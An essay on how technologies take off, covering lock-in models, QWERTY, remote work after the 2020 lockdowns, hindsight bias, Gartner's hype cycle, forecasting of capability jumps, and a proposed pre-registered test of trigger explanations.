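Brian Arthur published the standard model of this idea in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people use it. Suppose a buyer values their favourite g more than its rival, and each existing user adds r to a technology's value. The buyer will then choose the rival if it is more than g/r users ahead. Once either technology has that lead, every buyer chooses it whatever their taste, so the lead can only grow, which Arthur called lock-in.

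Suppose that a lead of ten users is just enough to make everyone switch. Until then the lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, like a running score of coin tosses. From a level start, A and B are equally likely to win, and it takes an average of 100 buyers to settle the matter. If A is ahead by d users, its chance of winning is

(10 + d) / 20

A publicity stunt that gives A five extra users at the start therefore raises its chance from 50% to 75%. Once A is 1,000 users ahead, five extra users for B make no difference. If additional users add no value (r is zero), lock-in never happens and the two technologies keep sharing the market.

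People may never adopt the technology that would have been better in the long run. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. Every buyer sensibly chooses A, although B would have been worth as much with 30 adopters and more beyond that.

Paul David had already described a famous case in 1985, the QWERTY keyboard. By the usual account, its designer arranged the letters in the 1870s to stop the typewriter's metal arms from jamming. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented another layout in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments found that its greater speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work, yet hardly anyone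 switched.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. Dvorak had a financial interest in the layout and had probably been involved in the Navy's tests. In a more careful government study in 1956, typists switching to Dvorak's layout needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, just to get back to their old QWERTY speed. With further training, they improved less than a group that trained on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, any large employer could have retrained its own typists and kept the profit, without waiting for anyone else to switch.

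I find that argument hard to answer as a case against David's example of a costly mistake.

But it concerns whether QWERTY was worse, not whether another layout could have become standard. Germany and France have used variants, QWERTZ and AZERTY, for more than a century, and neither has switched to the other's. Language explains part of the difference, since Z is much more common in German than in English. Even so, a layout evidently lasts once people have learned it, and an early accident could have made a somewhat different one standard without much disadvantage to anyone.

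A trigger can determine which rival wins only if it comes while the rivals are still close and something ties later users to earlier ones. Separation between groups can also keep them on different paths. Clancy describes how Soviet and American mathematics diverged during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years, then learned around 1990 that Soviet researchers had done extensive work on such problems.

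### Remote work after 2020

The lockdowns of 2020 are a good case for estimating how much a trigger changed the date of adoption, because surveys had measured working from home for decades beforehand. According to US figures compiled by the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, full days at home made up less than 3% of paid workdays in the mid-1990s and about 7% in 2019. The share jumped to about 60% in May 2020, then fell as offices reopened. In mid-2023 it was 28%, four times the 2019 share.

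To estimate the effect, one projects the earlier trend forward as if nothing had happened and subtracts it from what did happen. To estimate how far the date moved, one asks when the projected trend would have reached 28%. The answer depends heavily on the shape of the projection. This table assumes 2.8% in 1995 and 7% in 2019:

| Assumed growth after 2019 | Year the share reaches 28% |
|---|---|
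| The same number of percentage points each year | About 2139 |
| An S-curve that levels off at 37% | About 2078 |
| The same percentage growth each year | About 2055 |

The 37% is Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman's 2020 estimate of the share of American jobs that people could do entirely from home. All three curves pass through the same two points, but they differ by more than 80 years. More data from before 2019 would help choose between them, although slow early growth looks much the same on all three.

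All of them also assume that the trend would have continued unchanged. By 2019 most homes had fast internet and video calls were cheap, so working from home might soon have spread faster even without a pandemic. If its percentage growth had tripled, the share would have reached 28% in about 2031. A projection can't rule this out, because it is based only on what had happened by 2019.

Another weakness is that the lockdowns may not explain all of the lasting rise. American employers were short of workers in 2021 and 2022, which made it harder to order people back to the office.

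Comparing places where the shock was larger with places where it was smaller partly avoids this problem. Cevat Giray Aksoy and colleagues surveyed full-time workers in 27 countries in 2021 and early 2022. In countries with stricter lockdowns over the whole pandemic, employers planned to allow more working from home afterwards. These were only plans, and countries differ in many other ways, but a trend that was going to speed up everywhere would not produce this pattern.

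The same survey suggests why a temporary shock had a lasting effect. Most people were pleasantly surprised by how much they got done at home, and employers planned more home working for those who had been more surprised. Bloom and colleagues had already published an experiment in 2015 in which call-centre staff at a Chinese travel company did 13% better when they worked from home, but it persuaded far fewer managers than several months of trying home working themselves. As in the earlier arithmetic, an event can bring adoption forward a lot if the technology was already worth using and people didn't know it.

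The shock also changed what people invented. Bloom, Davis and Yulia Zhestkova searched the text of US patent applications for technologies that support working from home, such as video conferencing. These technologies' share of new applications more than doubled between January and September 2020, far above its previous peak. Applications usually stay secret for 18 months, so a count published in 2021 could include only the minority released sooner, which may not be typical. An application is also not a useful product. Still, the timing fits the lockdowns much better than it fits a gradual trend.

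This redirection makes the counterfactual harder to estimate. Better software may have helped remote work spread later, but some of that software exists because of the lockdowns. Counting all of it as part of the trend would understate the trigger's effect, while attributing it all to the trigger would ignore the improvements that were coming anyway.

The lockdowns most likely brought today's level of home working forward by at least a decade, and perhaps by several. It will take longer to learn whether they changed more than the timing. If countries with light lockdowns gradually catch up with the others, only the timing changed. If they are still far behind in the 2040s, and their jobs and homes are otherwise similar, the lockdowns will have had a lasting effect on how much people in some countries work from home.

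## Why do explanations given afterwards fit so well, and can they predict?

Economists can estimate how the lockdowns affected remote work because surveys had been measuring it for decades. Most explanations of a take-off have no such record to draw on. People come up with them after they know how things turned out, and the explanations nearly always fit. Many would fit just as well if the supposed trigger had made no difference.

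### Hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an event they did not know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then judged how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Four other groups were also told how the event had ended, but each was told a different outcome, so three of them were told a false one.

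Students who read only the account gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57%. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among those who read only the account. Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students judged an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. Doubling the odds would turn a 30% chance that chatbots would take off in 2022 into about 46%.

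Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. People looking for a trigger do much the same when they pick one event out of many because they know what came next.

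Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another 94 students tried to guess the answers of people who did not know the outcome, and guessed 8.7 points too high. Both groups misjudged what people would have thought without knowing the outcome. That is an error even though learning the outcome might reasonably raise someone's own estimate, since it can teach them something about the situation.

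Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, these people remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work, with 890 people, and two failed attempts. The size of the effect in these tasks is therefore uncertain. But fifty years of research has found hindsight bias in many other settings, and warning people about it does little to reduce it.

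Hindsight can make a success look obvious and the delay before it look foolish. Everyone who now says that a deep network could have won the ImageNet contest in 2010 knows that one won in 2012. The chips and pictures already existed in 2010, but a researcher then also had a dozen other promising ideas to choose from, most of which are now forgotten.

### Only the winners

The electric motor, the mouse, AlexNet and ChatGPT are all well documented because they succeeded. In the chapter "Invention" of *The Shock of the Old*, the historian of technology David Edgerton argues that we have histories only of some inventions that later did well, and no history of invention as a whole. Most inventions fail. Owners keep 10% or fewer of patents in force for the full term, and most turn out to be worth nothing.

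A pattern can fit every success and still not predict which technologies will succeed. Suppose 100 technologies are improving and each gets a well-publicised launch, but only 20 take off. A historian who studies only those 20 will find a trend and a launch in every case, but the other 80 had both too. To learn whether launches matter, the historian would also need to study technologies that were improving but had no launch. If 20% of those took off too, the launches made no difference.

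### Movable dates

People have a lot of freedom in deciding when a capability first existed, as the history of virtual reality shows. Palmer Luckey founded Oculus, which first offered its Rift headset to the public in 2012. In an interview that Gwern quotes, Luckey says someone could have built the Rift for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and about $500 in 2008, but nobody was paying attention. Jaron Lanier, who had worked on virtual reality since the 1980s, attributes the delay to the price of sensors, displays and batteries. Gwern agrees with Lanier and adds that cheap, sharp little screens came from making billions of smartphones.

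If Luckey is right, lack of attention held the capability back for four or five years, and almost anything that attracted attention could have been the trigger. But there may have been hardly any delay to explain if Lanier is right. Luckey also has an interest in the explanation that the missing ingredient was someone like him. Because most homes still have no headset, a third person could say that the useful product has yet to arrive.

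It is just as easy to choose a different trigger afterwards. In a 2013 interview, also quoted by Gwern, someone who followed the phone industry recalls expecting smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and being disappointed "over and over again". Then "suddenly a catalyst took hold". He doesn't name the catalyst. It could be the iPhone, which most readers will think of and which went on sale in 2007, but Apple's App Store in 2008 and the cheaper Android phones that followed fit equally well.

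### Something always happened just before

In a busy field, an explainer can hardly fail to find a trigger. If an AI company releases seven models at random times over ten months, the chance that a given three-month period contains at least one release is

1 − e^(−2.1) = 88%

Adding the releases of two or three rivals makes it nearly certain. Take-offs rarely have an exact date, so the explainer can also shift the three-month window slightly to include a better candidate.

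Edgerton's example from before computers is the "sailing ship effect", the claim that an old industry improves only when a new technology threatens it. Sailing ships got better after steamships appeared, and gas lights got a better mantle after electric light arrived, but Edgerton finds no evidence that invention in either industry depended on such a threat. He considers condoms a more convincing case, because invention sped up after the contraceptive pill came out, but he thinks the special circumstances of that industry may explain it.

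### Triggers that failed

A fair test of the model has to include events that looked like triggers but had little effect. Some of them involved the same products, or the same lockdowns, as the famous successes.

| Would-be trigger | What became common | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Siri on the iPhone (2011) and Amazon's Alexa speaker (2014) | Setting timers, playing music and asking simple questions by voice | Handing errands to an assistant |
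| Facebook's purchase of Oculus (2014) | Headsets among some gamers | Virtual reality in most homes |
| Google's Duplex demonstration (2018) | A limited booking service | Software that phones businesses on people's behalf |
| Lockdowns (2020) | Video meetings | Meetings in virtual reality |

Someone using the model in March 2020 could probably have predicted that video calls would spread more widely than virtual reality. Most office workers already had a laptop with a camera and could install the software for free. To meet in virtual reality, everyone needed a headset that cost hundreds of dollars. Facebook released a cheaper one, the Quest 2, that October. It sold well for a headset, but by then people had grown used to meeting on a flat screen.

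Early voice assistants were also fairly easy to judge, since anyone could ask Siri to arrange a trip and see it fail. But a great many people did adopt them for small tasks, so whether they count as failures depends on what they were supposed to trigger.

Duplex is a harder case. In May 2018 Google played recordings in which Duplex phoned a hair salon and a restaurant, saying "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered did not seem to notice that they were talking to a machine. One can now explain that the software added little, because a phone call takes only a few minutes and many restaurants already took bookings online.

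That explanation is easy to give today, but in November 2022 the same reasoning would have counted against ChatGPT. People already had search engines, Meta's free chatbot had failed to catch on that summer, and Meta had just taken down its Galactica demo after three days. The model can rule out a technology that plainly lacks a complement. It is much less able to predict which of several products near the threshold will succeed, which is where people most want a forecast.

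### Two objections from historians

The sociologists of technology Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in 1984 that success and failure need the same kind of explanation. In their view, saying that a machine spread because it worked, or disappeared because it didn't, explains nothing. People first have to agree on what counts as working, and different groups may want different things. In their best-known example, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many women and older riders saw it as dangerous. Air-filled tyres were first meant to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not care about vibration, but they changed their minds about the tyres when riders using them began to win races.

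Many accounts of thresholds are circular. For example, someone might say that ChatGPT took off because it was good enough and that Galactica failed because it was not. If the only evidence that ChatGPT had passed the threshold is that people used it, the threshold doesn't explain why they used it. Both models wrote convincing falsehoods, but users' expectations might explain the different outcomes, since OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research preview and Meta offered Galactica as a tool for scientists.

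Performance still matters under Pinch and Bijker's principle. AlexNet's error rate was ten percentage points below the runner-up's before anyone had copied it. A historian can safely cite a measure like that as a cause, because it doesn't depend on what happened next.

Edgerton complains that histories of technology follow novelty and neglect use. In his view, most change comes from techniques moving from one place to another, and nearly all countries and firms have imitated far more than they have invented. Older or simpler techniques can also replace newer ones. Cuba brought back oxen after it lost its supply of tractors. In 2001, after the collapse of the Soviet economy, a report from Moldova described people using spinning wheels and butter churns again. Taiwan once broke up a large share of the world's old ships in specialised docks, but by 1995 most of that work had moved to South Asia,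 where thousands of barefoot workers did it on beaches.

The model could describe such reversals, since a tractor stops being worthwhile when there is no fuel for it. In practice, people use the model to explain arrivals, mostly a technology's first arrival in a rich country. Edgerton's objection is therefore mainly about which questions people ask. It suggests that they have been looking at an unusual sample of cases, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation of a take-off is wrong.

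### What would count as good evidence?

In an essay for The Roots of Progress about inventions that seem to have come late, Crawford sets out stricter rules. One is to be precise about the invention. People sometimes claim that the ancient world had the steam engine, because Hero of Alexandria described a ball that spins when steam escapes from it. But Hero's device had little in common with James Watt's engine, which produced a quarter of a million times more torque, according to an analysis Crawford cites.

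Crawford asks for different evidence depending on the claim. Anyone arguing that something could have come much earlier has to check every part, material and manufacturing process. The claim that it could not have come earlier requires evidence of strong demand, several serious attempts that fell short, a measurable gap between those attempts and the success, and a new component that accounts for the gap.

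The electronic computer meets this standard. Armies badly wanted fast calculation during the Second World War. The Harvard Mark I, which used mechanical relays, worked but was slow. ENIAC, completed in 1945, used vacuum tubes and multiplied more than 2,000 times faster. Crawford concludes that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907. But this doesn't explain the 38 years between the amplifier and ENIAC. Crawford thinks the tubes may have been too unreliable for part of that time, or that only an insight may have been missing. Even excellent evidence that a component was missing therefore gives only the earliest possible date for an invention.

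By these rules, the claim that deep networks needed graphics chips is strong, because the Lugano group ran an old algorithm on new hardware and measured the difference. The claim that GPT-3 lacked only a chat window is weak, because it leaves out the training that InstructGPT needed.

Crawford also gives a rough guide to which delays are surprising. A gap of a decade or more between a key component and a product on sale is normal, as is a gap of two or three decades after a scientific discovery. A long wait is stranger when the invention would obviously have been valuable to a major industry, which makes the cotton gin a better puzzle than the wheeled suitcase.

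### The hype cycle

The best-known attempt to forecast from such patterns is the hype cycle, a five-stage chart that the research company Gartner introduced in 1995. First, an "innovation trigger", such as a breakthrough or an early demonstration, attracts publicity. Expectations rise to a peak, then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when trials disappoint. They recover along a "slope of enlightenment" as suppliers improve their products. Mainstream adoption starts to take off on the "plateau of productivity".

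In Gartner's hype cycle, the innovation trigger sets off publicity rather than adoption, often before a usable product exists. Adoption comes several stages later, and the chart shows no event that starts it. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) describes the chart as a curve of expectations laid over an S-shaped curve of maturity, and notes that researchers have only sketched how the two affect each other. The chart therefore can't predict how long a technology will stay in the trough of disillusionment, or whether it will get out.

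Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, reviewed Gartner's hype cycle chart critically because of its "proclaimed capacity to forecast technological development". *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) reports that few researchers have systematically checked the chart against data gathered as events happened. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) attempted this using Gartner's own placements over the years, extending earlier work by the investor Michael Mullany. It found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Cloud computing, solar power and social media spread without a general bust. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, about six in ten did not come back. Examples of faded excitement include Web3 and home 3D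 printers. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, from Mullany's firm Icon Ventures, concluded that the predictions had held up "not that well".

Those shares are uncertain because they depend on where Gartner's analysts chose to put each technology, and because a technology that had not recovered by 2024 may still do so. But they would have to be very wrong for the chart to work as a forecast. Its curve always rises again after the trough, while the record suggests that technologies recover less than half the time.

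The Economist's article also shows how tempting it is to see a trough in the latest figures. The share of American companies using AI to produce goods and services had just slipped from 5.4% to 5.1%, and The Economist concluded that "easy come, easy go" was a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle. About a year later, the Census Bureau put the share at just under 10%.

Many of Gartner's forecasts are hard to mark right or wrong. In the 2010s, Pew Research Center reported that Gartner expected virtual personal assistants to reach the plateau in "5 to 10 years or less". That forecast came true if ChatGPT counts, but failed if it meant Siri and Alexa running people's errands. Gartner (2016) assessed more than 2,000 technologies that year alone, which is plenty of material for a proper test.

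Some of Gartner's latest forecasts are easier to check because they have dates and numbers. Gartner (2026) reports that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents and that more than 60% expect to within two years. It also forecasts that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Whether anyone can check this will still depend on what counts as deploying or cancelling. The 60% figure also measures only what organisations intend to do, and firms that planned new lithography technologies usually took twice as long as they had expected.

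### Right ideas at the wrong time

Gwern argues that people can often foresee which technologies will succeed but hardly ever when. The main example is a 1988 book by Stewart Brand about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers expected much of what became ordinary in the 1990s and 2000s. Few of the people in it made a fortune from being right. General Magic, founded in 1989, imagined a networked world of small touchscreen devices, but Apple and Google made the money.

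Even a good forecast is of little use to a founder. Suppose a product will become worthwhile sometime in the next ten years, with every year equally likely, and a new company has enough money to last two years. If the company starts at a random time during the decade, it has at most a 20% chance of being in business when the product becomes worthwhile. Waiting until the moment is obvious doesn't help either, because somebody else will have got there first. Even knowing which industry will succeed may not make an investor rich. Of the 272 car companies in the United States in 1909, three came to dominate the industry, and two of those later went bankrupt.

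Researchers are not much help in predicting timing, because they have no reason to recommend a long wait. Luckey says nobody working on virtual reality wants to publish a paper concluding that the field is useless now and should have no jobs for 20 years.

Gwern's remedy is to retry failed ideas less and less often, but never stop entirely. This resembles Thompson sampling, a statistical method for choosing between options with unknown rewards. The chance of picking each option equals the current estimate of the chance that it is the best. A funder who thinks there is a 5% chance that virtual reality is now the best option would choose it one time in 20, and more often after an encouraging result. The strategy suits a government or a large fund better than a founder, who can survive only a few failures. Gwern thinks a funder can still use Moore's law, the long and steady growth in the number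 of transistors on a chip, to judge timing to within a decade or so.

Gwern's evidence has the faults that the essay describes. A book whose predictions came true makes a better story than one whose predictions failed, and Gwern doesn't count the Media Lab's misses. A 1988 description of a pocket computer also sounds more exact to someone who owns a smartphone. Still, Gwern lists many failed predecessors of famous companies, and these support the rival to the trigger explanation, which is that people keep trying an idea until one attempt happens to come late enough.

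### Can anyone forecast the jumps?

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, October 2026) tested forecasts of technical progress against later data. M'Hamdi and Jeong collected about 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two distributors of electronic components. Punctuated equilibrium is a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of little change broken by short bursts. To look for this pattern, they tracked the frontier of each capability, such as the speed of a memory chip. They set the frontier at the level that only the best 1% of a year's products reached, and did not lower it when later products were worse. They counted a rise of more than about 26% from one observed year to the next as an advance.

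Progress came in jumps. In the 29 capabilities that M'Hamdi and Jeong studied most closely, 49 of 63 bursts of progress lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, an average of 79% of the total improvement came in the first year, measured on a logarithmic scale.

These figures rule out smooth progress, but they don't show that anything set off the jumps. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in about 11% of the years observed. If equal advances came at random at that rate, with no progress in between, 89% of bursts would last one year, and the first year would bring 89% of the improvement. So the real advances were, if anything, slightly less concentrated than random ones. Also, if a period is defined as starting with a jump, most of its progress will seem to come at the start.

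M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast the advances in the wider set with two statistical models. The simpler model used four facts about a capability's past, including its recent progress and the time since its last advance. The other added 20 facts about the market, such as competition between manufacturers and growth in the number of products. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted both models only to data from earlier years and compared the forecasts with what happened.

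The richer model did worse in 15 of the 19 years. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of likely and unlikely advances, its score was 0.042 lower on average. It was also overconfident. In the 40 cases where it put the chance of an advance between 30 and 40%, an advance followed only 10% of the time. Extra facts make it easier to fit the past, because some will match it by accident. A historian who adds a price cut, a famous demonstration and a change of mood to the story of a take-off runs the same risk, and has no later year to test the story on.

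The timing results were weak too. If advances became more likely the longer a capability had gone without one, a forecaster could say that one was due. In the data, the odds fell by about 9% with each year of waiting. But advances were more common in some periods than in others, and once M'Hamdi and Jeong adjusted for this, chance could easily have produced the pattern. Only one of their four timing tests gave a clear result before this adjustment, and none did after it. They had only 109 complete waits, so they could have missed a modest pattern.

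The study covers the performance of components on sale, so it is evidence about the trend but not directly about adoption. It has no data on prices, sales or the cost of switching, which may matter more than the market facts it includes. Trends that average over many products, such as the falling price of AI, can be much steadier than progress in a single capability. But a given user may be waiting for one capability, and the timing of its next jump seems very hard to predict.

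### A version that could fail

The model could make real predictions if its users wrote down the details before they knew the outcome. Software that phones businesses on people's behalf, as Duplex did, makes a convenient example. Suppose that a successful call saves five minutes and a wrong booking costs an hour. The software breaks even when the share of failed bookings, e, satisfies

5(1 − e) = 60e

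which gives about 7.7%. This threshold comes from costs alone, so nobody can adjust it later to match the date of the take-off. The other entries could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Item | Written down in advance |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Share of adults who had software phone a business for them in the past month |
| Take-off | A rise from under 5% to over 15% within a year |
| Trend | Failed bookings, now 20%, halve every year |
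| Threshold | 7.7% failed bookings, reached in about 17 months |
| Qualifying events | A free release on phones that at least a quarter of adults own, or a law that makes businesses accept such calls |
| Chance of take-off within a year of an event before the threshold | 5% |
| Chance of take-off within a year of an event after the threshold | 60% |
| Chance of take-off in a year after the threshold without an event | 20% |

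Some results would now count against the model. If a take-off lasts while a fifth of bookings still fail, the threshold was wrong. If take-offs are as common without a qualifying event as with one, the trend is enough to explain them without a trigger. An event that isn't on the list can't be named as the trigger later, however well it fits.

A single technology would be too few to settle much, but 20 could be enough. If all 20 pass their thresholds and then have a qualifying event, we would expect about 12 to take off within a year on these numbers. If events make no difference, we would expect about four. The chance of eight or more take-offs would be 98% in the first case and 3% in the second. Someone would have to choose the 20 in advance, from a list that includes unpromising candidates. They should also be unrelated, which is difficult in AI because a single new model can push many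 capabilities over their thresholds at once.

Companies also tend to launch a product when they expect people to want it, so launches and rises in use would coincide even if the launches had no effect. A fairer test would use events whose timing doesn't depend on demand, such as a court ruling, or a release that reaches some countries a year before others because of their laws.
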